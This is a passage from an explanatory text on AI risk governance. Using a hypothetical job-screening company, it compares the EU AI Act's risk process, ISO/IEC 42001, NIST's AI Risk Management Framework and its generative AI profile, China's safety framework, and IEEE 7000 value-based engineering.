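The company could meet its rule by making the software worse for group A, which would add 240 wrongful rejections to the original total and help no qualified applicant. The version with the fewest wrongful rejections fails the rule. Someone who cares most about discrimination will prefer the redesigned software, while someone who cares most about the number of lost opportunities may prefer the version that is better for group A. The company could rule out the worst version by capping the total, but it would first have to recognize the need for a cap and choose the number.

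Even the redesigned software's pass is uncertain. If the year's applicants are a random sample of future applicants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to two points. Gasiola and colleagues explain that an assessor can use the upper end of such a range to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. The redesigned software fails if the company uses the upper end, so the company's choice determines whether it or the applicants bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

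### Residual risk and monitoring

The 20 excess rejections are part of the residual risk. Article 9 requires a provider to judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable. The second judgement matters because several small risks can fall on the same people. Suppose the software also slightly marks down foreign qualifications and unusual CV layouts, and each effect is within its limit. A migrant returning to work after raising children could be affected by all three. If the company only adds up the harm across all applicants, the total won't show her combined risk. It could instead look separately at the people who bear the most risk, but it would have to decide that they deserve the extra attention.

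The draft's process continues after release, when the provider collects information about the system, reviews it and acts on it. Hiring software is hard to monitor because the client never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. The records don't show which rejections were wrong, so finding them requires a separate check, such as having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications. Punzi and colleagues suggest collecting evidence that includes automated alerts when a measure of bias crosses a threshold. They also recommend watching for changes in a third-party model, since an update could make scores inconsistent or unfair. The provider has to decide how much checking to pay for, and how bad the results must be before it withdraws software that clients are using.

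### Principles that translate well

Safety fits this process best because engineers developed the process to prevent injuries. People mostly agree on what an injury is, and investigators can count injuries and often trace them to a product. Robustness also translates well into a design requirement. A tester can change the layout of a CV, run it through the software again and see whether the score changes. People can agree that layout shouldn't affect the score without agreeing on a theory of justice.

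Fairness can only partly be turned into a design requirement, because teams can measure it in ways that conflict. Suppose 25% of group A's applicants are qualified but only 10% of group B's. A recruiter who advanced every qualified applicant and no one else would have a wrongful rejection rate of zero in both groups, but would badly fail the company's 90% rule. Which measure is better depends partly on why a smaller share of group B is qualified and whether an employer should help to correct that. The company can't answer either question from its test data.

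Privacy is also partly measurable. A company can count data leaks, but Gasiola and colleagues describe privacy harms that leave no visible evidence, such as a loss of control over one's life or fear of future misuse. Courts sometimes award money for such harms, as when an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But an award that settles one claim after the event gives a developer little help in weighing many small intrusions in advance.

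### Principles that translate badly

Multiplying probability by severity is a poor way to assess harms to dignity, because a low enough probability can offset any harm. Suppose a team rates a deeply humiliating outcome at severity 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a minor annoyance at severity 1 with a probability of 1 in 2. The expected harm is 0.1 for the humiliation and 0.5 for the annoyance, so the annoyance takes priority. Many people would reject that ranking. The EU Charter calls human dignity inviolable, and the draft recognises absolute rights, which may never be limited.

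Gasiola and colleagues argue for judging a harm's severity before considering its probability. They find this order in the AI Act, which prohibits some practices regardless of how probable the harm is. Multiplying severity by probability can give a severe but unlikely harm, such as humiliation, a low risk score. Their approach would prevent this, although people would still have to agree on which harms are severe enough.

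Dignity is also hard to address because risk management mostly looks for things that could go wrong, and an applicant may object to being reduced to a score even if the software works perfectly. If she is right, the harm happens to every applicant, and the only complete control is to stop scoring people. Lawmakers have banned some practices of this kind. For example, the Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons.

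A loss of autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, often involves no clear event that a team could count. For example, people who hear that hiring software penalises career breaks may cut short their parental leave. Nobody has rejected them, and they may regard the decision as their own. Asking them would only partly help, because people can be unaware that their rights are being interfered with, as the draft notes about covert surveillance. A team can take related measurements, such as how often recruiters overrule the software or whether applicants receive an explanation, but good results would not show that applicants were free of the software's influence.

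Democratic values are even harder to turn into design requirements, because the damage may not fall on any identifiable person. The AI Act's stated aims include protecting democracy and the rule of law, but the draft's process covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One company's hiring software is unlikely to do detectable damage to democracy. But if most newspapers and government departments used similar software, they could gradually exclude the same kinds of people from public life, and no provider would discover this by testing its own product. Article 9 also limits providers' duties to risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. Such damage is also hard to measure, as it has no obvious unit. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission stated in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not quantify the impact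 on fundamental rights, at least in money.

A partial remedy is to rank harms without measuring them. Gasiola and colleagues note that courts already do this when they decide that one right outweighs another, and that several researchers have proposed scales from low to very high. The screening company could rank secretly analysing applicants' faces as a worse interference than asking for their dates of birth. But the ranking would not show how many medium harms are as bad as one high harm, which the company needs to know when a control would protect a few people but harm many others.

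## What do ISO, IEC and NIST ask of AI developers?

The screening company can't calculate how many medium harms are as bad as one high harm, so someone has to decide. Two documents help companies organise such decisions. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance with no certificate. A company that follows either one will decide who accepts risks and on what grounds, and keep a record, but it has to come up with the grounds itself.

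### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) applies to any organisation, of any size, that provides or uses products or services with AI. Both a bank that buys the screening software and the company that wrote it could seek a certificate. CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, and standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it. Adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, for which the European committee drafted a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286.

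The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Under clause 4, the screening company must establish what its software is for, what role it plays (as a developer, provider or user of AI) and who its "interested parties" are. These include anyone a decision can affect, such as applicants. But the company determines which parties are relevant to its management system and which of their requirements it will address. It also sets the management system's scope, so it could include the screening software but leave out a newer product that predicts which employees will resign.

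Clause 5 requires top management to write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. This list includes no ethical principles, so the screening company could write a valid policy that never mentions fairness, although discrimination law would still count as an applicable requirement.

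Clause 6, on planning, covers the assessments of risk and impact. The company then has to provide money and competent staff (clause 7), carry out its assessments and controls (clause 8), audit itself and report to top management (clause 9), and correct failures (clause 10). Correcting a failure includes removing its cause. If a tester let a version go out without the fairness test, the company would have to run the test and also find out why she skipped it, perhaps because the test took two days and the schedule allowed one.

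Most of this structure comes from a template that ISO uses for all its management system standards, so a company with an ISO 9001 system can reuse its audits and reviews. The certification body Schellman points out in *The ISO 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) that clauses 6 and 8 differ by also covering how AI affects individuals and the public. ISO/IEC left the choice of methods open, so an organisation can combine other standards and frameworks with its own experience. This makes the standard usable by both a hospital and a games studio, but it contains no instructions for running tests.

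### Risk assessment and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives" that ISO 31000 includes. Its risk assessment still requires a company to identify the risks that help or hinder it in reaching its AI objectives. The company must estimate the consequences of those risks for itself, individuals and society and, where possible, their likelihood. It then compares the results with its risk criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

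In the impact assessment, the company must work out and document how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must then take the results into account in the risk assessment.

Without this step, the screening company could again put its own objectives first, as it did when it ranked emails with the wrong name above the career-break problem. If its main objective is to cut recruiters' reading time, quickly rejecting applicants with career breaks even helps it meet that objective. An impact assessment should ensure that the risk assessment includes the harm to those applicants.

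However, the company only has to consider this harm. It must have criteria for acceptable risk, but it writes them itself, and a designated manager can approve whatever risk remains after treatment. An auditor could object if a criterion contradicted the law or the company's own policy. The auditor can compare a ten-point gap with a policy that promises "equal treatment of women and men at every stage", but has almost nothing to compare it with if the policy is "responsible innovation". This makes a company that promises less easier to certify, which works against the standard's aim of encouraging responsibility.

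### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, from policies and staff to data, suppliers and customers. ISO/IEC define a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and add that controls may not always have the intended effect. Four of them bear directly on the screening company:

- A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. The accompanying guidance recommends protection from reprisals, which matters to a tester who wants to stop a release.
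- A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define how it will test a system and specify criteria for using those tests.
- A.7.4 requires it to set data-quality requirements and make sure its data meets them.
- A.8.3 requires a way for interested parties, including applicants, to report harm from the system.

The data-quality control in ISO/IEC 42001 can miss data that is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Pierre (2026), in *AI Ethics*, describes a commercial algorithm that American health providers used to estimate patients' future needs from their past healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The cost records may still have been complete and accurate. ISO/IEC 42001 defines data quality by whether data meets the organisation's own requirements in a given context, so a developer that required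 only completeness and accuracy would have satisfied the definition. An impact assessment was more likely than a data check to reveal the mistake of treating cost as a measure of need.

Pierre, who sits on the ISO/IEC committee for AI, proposes a matrix that maps risks and controls to the stages of a system's life cycle, and uses a human-resources system as an example. The matrix would help here because a team filling in the row for "choice of target" would have to write down what it was predicting and why.

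A company does not have to use every control in Annex A. It first determines which controls its risks call for, then checks the annex for any it has missed. It can also add its own controls. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. A company that builds everything itself and buys no data could reasonably leave out the control on suppliers. The screening company would struggle to justify excluding A.5.4, on effects on individuals, because its product makes judgements about individuals.

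This makes the standard flexible and the risk assessment very important. The company must document every risk it identifies, together with the measures that address it. If it misses a risk, the standard requires no control for that risk, and the auditor will still find the statement complete.

### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means auditors found that an organisation's AI management system, within a stated scope, met clauses 4 to 10 of the standard and the Annex A controls that apply to it. Auditors work from samples of records and interviews. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly follow-up audits.

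Several large developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 covering four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other companies. The certificate concerns how Amazon manages those services. It does not cover the rest of Amazon's AI or how other companies trained the models offered through Bedrock.

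The certificate also doesn't show how strict the holder's criteria are. Suppose two companies sell screening software, and one limits the gap in wrongful rejections to one percentage point while the other allows ten. If both test before every release, keep records and have a manager approve the results, they could hold the same certificate. A sensible client would also ask for the Statement of Applicability and the risk criteria. Whether certification changes how companies behave is a separate, empirical question.

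### The supporting documents

ISO and IEC have published other documents to help with parts of this work. Only some of them contain requirements.

| Document | What it is for | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Running an AI management system | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Auditing and certifying such systems | Requirements for certification bodies |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Managing AI risks | Guidance |
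| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Assessing a system's impacts | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | Reducing unwanted bias in machine learning | Techniques, in a type of document that may include requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | Understanding and measuring bias | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022 | Ethical and societal concerns | Information only |

"TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects still under development, and "TR" stands for technical report, which is purely informative. TR 24027 and TS 12791 are the most relevant to fairness. TR 24027 explains where bias comes from and describes several ways to measure it, two of which the screening company has already used. The company tested demographic parity when it compared the shares of women and men whom the software passes on, and equality of opportunity when it compared how often the software wrongly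 rejects qualified people in each group. The report leaves the choice between these measures to its readers. TS 12791 describes how a team that has found a bias can reduce it by changing the data or the model's training.

Of the ISO/IEC documents on AI, TR 24368 deals most directly with ethics. It gives an overview of ethical theories, principles and practices, but its scope rules out advocating any particular set of values, so a developer who consults it will find a range of possible answers rather than a recommended one. This restriction is understandable, since the national bodies that vote on ISO/IEC documents come from countries with very different governments.

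ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, has moved a little in this direction. ISO published a new edition in September 2026, and the draft it circulated for comment in 2025 required top management to promote a quality culture and ethical behaviour, and staff to be aware of both. An auditor can ask what managers have done to promote ethical behaviour, and many companies will probably point to a code of conduct and a training session. It would be much harder for an auditor to fail a company for having the wrong idea of what ethical behaviour is.

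### NIST's framework

In 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to write a risk framework for AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency worked on it for 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. Partly because the framework is free, American companies often use it alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

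NIST's framework begins with seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST does not rank them, but it treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the others. It acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, a method that protects privacy can make predictions less accurate for groups with little data. NIST also warns that a system with little measured bias can still be unfair. For example, screening software might advance women and men at equal rates but be unusable for blind applicants.

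The framework has four functions for putting these values into practice. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories across them. Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Map covers finding out what a system is for and whom it could affect, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers decisions about the results. The subcategories describe outcomes, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", and an organisation chooses which to pursue.

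The screening company might use the functions like this. Under Govern, its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. Under Map, the team records the software's purpose, its expected benefits and its drawbacks, financial or otherwise. Under Measure, testers evaluate bias and record any risks they cannot measure, such as loss of dignity. Under Manage, someone determines whether the software achieves its purpose and whether its release should go ahead.

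Manage also includes considering alternatives to AI, a step that the European draft's risk process lacks. Subcategory 2.1 covers the resources needed to manage risks "along with viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". The screening company would have to consider whether its client could reduce the harm by not using the software, for example by having two recruiters each read a random half of the applications. This is close to UNESCO's principle of proportionality. A company that sells the software has an incentive to say no, but a client that follows the framework could ask the same question before buying.

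### Why NIST sets no risk tolerance

NIST's framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Each organisation determines its own tolerance under Map 1.5. Before deploying a system, it should show under Measure 2.6 that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance.

These two steps are slightly circular. The original screening software had a four-point gap in wrongful rejections. A company following the framework should not release it if its tolerance is one point, but can release it and describe the risk as within tolerance if its tolerance is five points.

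NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance because tolerance depends on the context, and laws, industry norms and policymakers all influence it. No single limit would make sense for both a music recommender and a system that directs ambulances. NIST is not a regulator, and companies might have ignored a voluntary framework that told them how many errors they could make. These are good reasons not to set a universal limit, but weaker reasons to let whoever profits from a system choose its limit. NIST could have recommended that developers publish their tolerances, or set them together with the people who bear the risk. The framework encourages consultation with affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company's tolerance also helps to determine whom it consults.

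NIST comes closest to setting a limit when it advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying an AI system if catastrophic risks are present, severe harms are already occurring or significant harms are imminent. Each organisation still has to judge for itself whether any of these conditions is met.

### The generative AI profile and later work

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or sector. In July 2024 NIST published one for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. President Biden had called for it in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the profile remained in place.

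The profile covers 12 risks, listed in the same online summary, and suggests more than 200 actions linked to the framework's subcategories. Some risks concern dangerous uses, such as getting information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others come from ordinary use, including confabulation, in which a system confidently produces false statements. The rest include harmful bias, data privacy, environmental impacts, intellectual property and "information integrity", which covers the spread of false or misleading content.

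Suppose the screening company adds a language model that summarises each application for the recruiter. The model might invent a criminal conviction, or describe the same career gap as "family leave" for one applicant and "unemployment" for another. The profile also covers risks from the value chain (the companies that supply parts of a system), such as updates to another company's model. The profile helps a team notice these problems, but the team must again use its own risk tolerance to decide how many invented convictions are too many.

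NIST has since concentrated on security and incidents. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft profile on cybersecurity with three areas, Secure, Detect and Thwart, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The profile gives guidelines for managing cybersecurity risks to AI systems and identifies ways to use AI in defence. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, which range from attacks on systems to harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work may include new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Such work would support accountability, because a job applicant harmed by a faulty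 update often can't tell whether to complain to the employer, the screening company or the company that supplied the model.

### A framework under two governments

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework under the Biden administration. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*.

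The likely effect on the text differs by topic. Diversity is the most clearly represented. One category in Govern gives priority to workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and two subcategories recommend that teams have members with varied demographics, disciplines and experience. The reason is practical as well as moral, since someone who has taken a career break is more likely to wonder how the software treats career breaks. Measure 2.12 refers to the environmental impact of training models but doesn't mention climate change by name, so an editor looking only for explicit mentions could leave it unchanged. Misinformation is covered mostly in the generative AI profile, a separate document.

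The White House did not list fairness or bias among the topics to remove. NIST could therefore keep the advice to test for bias while deleting the advice on who should help design the test. Engineers at the screening company would still compare women's and men's results, but they might have less reason to think of career breaks.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its framework for public comment. The draft keeps Govern, Map, Measure and Manage but is renamed the SI Risk Management Framework, with SI standing for "super intelligence". The new name follows the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order directed all agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", and that some still use the old term.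 Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

The new name could mislead a developer. As Giella notes, most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The screening company may therefore conclude that the framework does not cover software that sorts job applications, although version 1.0 covered such software and version 2.0 is its successor.

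The framework is voluntary, so a company that prefers the older values can keep using version 1.0. But lawmakers and other organisations can refer to the framework in their own rules. Under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, for example, a company facing an enforcement action can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, or with another recognised framework. If NIST removes a topic from the profile, a company that ignores the topic may still have that defence.

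ISO/IEC 42001 is harder for one government to change, because changes require a vote of national standards bodies. The two documents may now diverge on climate change. ISO and IEC require every organisation to determine whether it is relevant to its AI management system, so an American developer could have to consider the subject for its certificate while its own government removes it from the national framework. The ISO text isn't neutral either, since its drafters also chose which subjects to include, but they had to persuade more countries.

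### Fairness and accountability in both documents

NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches the framework's subcategories with the clauses and controls in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Readers can use it to trace a principle through both documents. The table below does this for two principles and gives the Annex A number of each control.

| Concern | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
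|---|---|---|
| Fairness: effects on people | A.5.4 and A.5.5, assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society | Measure 2.11, evaluating fairness and bias |
| Fairness: data | A.7.2 to A.7.6, on the source, quality and preparation of data | Map 2.3, including whether data is representative |
| Accountability: roles | Clause 5.3 and A.3.2, assigning responsibilities | Govern 2.1, documenting roles and lines of communication |
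| Accountability: leadership | Clauses 5.1 and 9.3, leadership and management review | Govern 2.3, executives taking responsibility for risk decisions |
| Accountability: complaints | A.8.3, letting outsiders report harm | Measure 3.3, letting people report problems and appeal outcomes |

Items matched in the crosswalk cover overlapping subjects, but their duties can differ. NIST's fairness outcome calls for an organisation to evaluate bias and document the results, whereas the ISO/IEC controls concern a system's effects on people in general. An organisation could carry out a thorough impact assessment under A.5.4 without calculating separate error rates for women and men. ISO/IEC 42001 names fairness mainly in Annex C, an informative list of objectives that an organisation might adopt. The contents page of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows privacy, safety and transparency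 in the same list.

Neither document sets a limit on unfairness, so the screening company could achieve the outcome in Measure 2.11 by recording its original four-point gap without reducing it.

Accountability fits these documents better because it is largely a matter of organisation. An auditor can check whether the head of product had the authority to approve a release, whether she signed the record and whether top management reviewed the results. A management system consists of such responsibilities, records and reviews, so a company can't meet clauses 5 and 9 without creating some accountability, at least internally.

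Accountability to people outside the company is weaker. An applicant who thinks the software wrongly rejected her needs to learn that software was involved, see the reasons and have someone reconsider the decision. NIST includes appeals in Measure 3.3. The crosswalk matches this to ISO/IEC controls on documentation for users, communication about incidents and external reporting, none of which requires a company to reconsider an individual decision. The screening company could meet A.8.3 with a web form, thank the applicant for her report and leave her rejection in place. She should be able to appeal under NIST's framework, but the framework is voluntary, so she can't compel the company to follow it.

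### China's framework and ethics reviews

China's closest equivalent to the NIST framework is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published in September 2024 and updated in September 2025. It covers risks in the technology itself, risks from its use and wider effects on society. The second version also grades risks by where an organisation uses a system, how capable the system is and how widely people use it, and it gives more attention to loss of human control. The framework is guidance, but ethics review is compulsory for some work. Trial measures in force since December 2023 require universities, research institutes and companies whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions to set up a review committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the organisation. The committee can reject a project before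 it starts. Outside experts must also review some projects, including algorithms that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that pose risks to safety or health. In August 2025 the industry ministry proposed more detailed review rules for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an ethics review committee, so a Chinese developer may have to justify a project's purpose to one when a certified company elsewhere would not. However, the developer appoints the committee, and most of its members can be the developer's own staff.

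## Can a standard make engineers start from values?

In China, a review committee can question a project's purpose before work starts. Under IEEE 7000-2021, developers discuss that purpose themselves, with the people their product would affect. They begin with what people value, decide which values the product should serve, and then consider risks, whereas a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework mostly looks for risks.

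The IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it the following year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Its method, Value-Based Engineering, comes mainly from Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who was vice chair of the group that wrote the standard. In *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann explains that "ethical" in the standard means compatible with the ethical values of the communities where people use a product.

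This definition has a weakness, because communities can have bad values. If the screening company's clients are men who prefer to hire people like themselves, software that marks down women would fit their values. The standard partly guards against this by bringing in moral theory, the law and people other than the client.

### Eliciting values

The team starts by describing what the system will do, where and with whom. The description includes services from other companies, since a supplier can undermine a value without the team noticing.

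Developers can build values into a product without discussing them. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) compares two voice assistants from 2017. When a user said "I am so sad", the American Alexa replied "I wish I had arms to cuddle you", while Russia's Yandex replied "No one said life is a fun event". The replies express compassion and toughness, neither of which appears in the usual lists of AI principles.

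To bring such choices into the open, the team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each drawn from a moral theory. For the screening software, they might work like this:

- **Utilitarianism:** Which values would the system promote or harm if many people used it? Recruiters would save time, and people with career breaks might lose interviews.
- **Virtue ethics:** How would it affect people's character in the long term? Recruiters who see only the top fifth of applicants might lose the habit of judging for themselves.
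- **Duty ethics:** Which personal principles does the team consider so important that society should preserve them? One engineer might answer that nobody should lose a job for having cared for a parent.

If the local culture has another philosophical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 54 ways its platform might violate values and 63 values it might promote. The team groups the answers around core values, which people want for their own sake, and then uses the law and philosophical literature to add aspects that the stakeholders missed.

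Spiekermann and Winkler advise teams not to begin with a ready-made list of principles. They describe students who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, which had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, chose helpfulness as the most important value because customers could summon staff quickly. The groups differed in two ways, so the visit may explain the result better than the list does. Customers who want quick service may also not know what else a shop can do with their location data.

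### Ranking values and deciding whether to build

Executives and stakeholder representatives then use the standard's seven criteria to rank the core values by importance to the organisation. For example, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, the organisation should not use people merely as a means, and leaders should be able to accept responsibility for the ranking under their personal maxims. The organisation also considers existing ethical guidelines, and Spiekermann and Winkler expect the ranking to respect the law and human rights agreements. In the fashion shop, this could move privacy back above helpfulness, or at least high enough to comply with data protection law.

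A value lead guides the team through these steps. This person needs to know moral philosophy and understand how engineers build systems. The value lead runs the discussions but is explicitly not "the person in charge of ethics", and managers and engineers remain responsible for the product.

The company decides whether to invest only after this work, so it can still choose not to build the system. This is an advantage over a process that assumes the product will be built. If the screening company's stakeholders concluded that ranking people by their resemblance to past hires was wrong, the company would have a documented reason to stop, but nobody outside the company can make it stop. The work may also come too late to change the company's plans. Spiekermann and Winkler report a case study of a telemedicine company whose management had already fixed the purpose of the business and showed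 limited willingness to change it.

### Privacy in a telemedicine service

Suppose a start-up plans a service in which a general practitioner (GP) sees patients online and refers them to specialists. In a workshop, a patient says she would not want a specialist treating her knee to read about her past depression. The team records privacy as a core value and informed consent as one of its qualities.

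The next step is an ethical value requirement, which turns that quality into something the organisation or the software must achieve. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example that information about consent should be "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". The team adds a number to make the requirement testable. It then identifies what could prevent the service from meeting the requirement and adds a control for each threat. The table follows the value through these steps, with invented details.

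| Step | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Before a GP shares a record, the patient can easily understand who will see which parts, and refuse |
| Threshold | At least 18 of 20 laypeople answer both points correctly after reading the consent screen |
| Threat | A patient in pain taps "agree" without reading |
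| System requirement | The software shall send only those parts of the record that the patient has selected for a named specialist |

The team keeps these entries in a value register, where numbers link each system requirement to the value behind it. If an engineer later proposes sending the whole record to save time, she can see whose concern led to the rule. Some requirements involve no software. For example, the start-up might need to hire staff to explain the consent screen by phone, or promise never to sell patients' data.

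By choosing this threshold, the start-up has decided to accept two people in 20 misunderstanding the screen. The test is also small, so the start-up would still have about a one in five chance of passing if only 80% of all patients would understand the screen.

### Do the three questions improve planning?

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three questions with product roadmapping, which companies commonly use to plan features. Seventy-one master's students in information systems worked on a bike courier app (12 students), a smart teddy bear for children (24) or a telemedicine service (35, in 18 teams). They first wrote a roadmap based on technological developments, competition and what they assumed users needed. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the moral theories, they answered the ethical questions about the same product. The researchers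 counted only ideas that had not already appeared in a student's roadmap.

| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Additional ideas from the ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The ethical questions also produced different kinds of value ideas. Technical values, such as ease of use and IT security, made up 62% of the ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% of those from the ethical questions. Values that concern individuals, such as free time and control, rose from 19% to 51%. The virtue question produced 44 of the 47 virtues the students identified. It also led to concerns that a risk register would probably miss, such as whether children who grow up with a digital companion will have less courage without it. Neither method made students think much about the environment.

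The zero for adverse effects is less surprising given that only the ethical task told students to write down harms. A fairer comparison would have followed the roadmap with the question "What could go wrong?" or used an ordinary risk assessment. The students also did the ethical task second, when they already knew the product. Excluding repeated ideas partly offsets this advantage, but Bednar and Spiekermann urge caution because they did not vary the order. The participants were students working for course credit, and experienced product managers might have thought of more harms unprompted.

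The study also measured ideas rather than products. A longer list of ideas can include trivial ones, and a company may ignore them all. Spiekermann and Winkler, who developed the method, acknowledge in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) that it is difficult to measure how ethical a system is. The researchers had an interest in the result, since Spiekermann helped write the standard and supervised Bednar's doctorate.

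The study still supports the modest conclusion that planners will list harms and overlooked people when asked and given time. A company could get some of this benefit by using the three questions without adopting the whole standard.

### Use in real projects

Evidence from companies consists mostly of accounts by people who chose the method. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes workshops for a private education provider that was planning a business management system with an AI assistant. The consultancy says the workshops revealed risks early and built trust with the works council, which represents employees. It gives no measurements and does not describe a change to the design, so readers can't tell what the provider would have built without the workshops.

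Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, applied the standard's categories to a product already in use, a career advice chatbot built on ChatGPT. A European public employment service had launched it in early 2024 and soon faced public criticism. The researchers took 16,908 conversations from two months and closely analysed 187 ethically sensitive ones, which contained 593 of the chatbot's outputs. They found nine core values and 32 ways in which the outputs undermined them. For example, the chatbot's recommendations subtly reinforced gender stereotypes. A simple test of whether women received varied suggestions would have missed this, because the chatbot did suggest a range of careers and so technically avoided discrimination.

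The study shows that the categories help researchers sort problems after release. It doesn't show that the employment service would have prevented them by using IEEE 7000 beforehand, or that another method would have found fewer. Spiekermann was again one of the researchers, and the team that developed the categories for this chatbot already knew the standard.

In Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025), practitioners reflect on the standard's creation and early use. Such reflections can help other companies anticipate difficulties, but they are not a trial, and no researchers unconnected with the method seem to have compared products built with and without it.

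Some consultants also promote the method as a way to comply with the AI Act. *Researchers Present Value-Based Engineering Solution to EU AI Act Compliance Challenges* (Werner, 2025) summarises a white paper in which the consultancy Innovethic argues that the method helps developers interpret the Act's open requirements on fundamental rights and risk management. The claim is plausible, but Werner's employer is a business partner of Innovethic. The notices in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, state that following the standard does not amount to complying with any law.

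### Cost, stakeholders and managers

Value-Based Engineering can be expensive. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that it would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", but that he would definitely use it again. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that companies applying it to an existing product must invest heavily and may have to give up suppliers who won't open their systems to inspection. A small company in a competitive market could lose clients to a rival that doesn't use it.

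The method's supporters reply that it produces more ideas for products and leads to more sustained investment. The student experiment supports the first claim, but little evidence supports the second. A more convincing reply is that changes cost less before anyone has written the software. The company could also start small, since IEEE offers the text for free and a workshop on the three questions takes a few days.

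The choice of stakeholders can also determine the result. The standard requires an organisation to be ready to include a wide group, but the organisation selects its members. The screening company can easily invite recruiters, whereas rejected applicants may not know that the software exists. If it invites only successful applicants, they may praise how quickly they got an interview. Companies can reduce this problem by inviting representatives they did not choose. Msg Plaut's client involved its works council, which employees elect. Job applicants have no such council, so the screening company might turn to a trade union or a charity for carers, but it would still be choosing who represents them.

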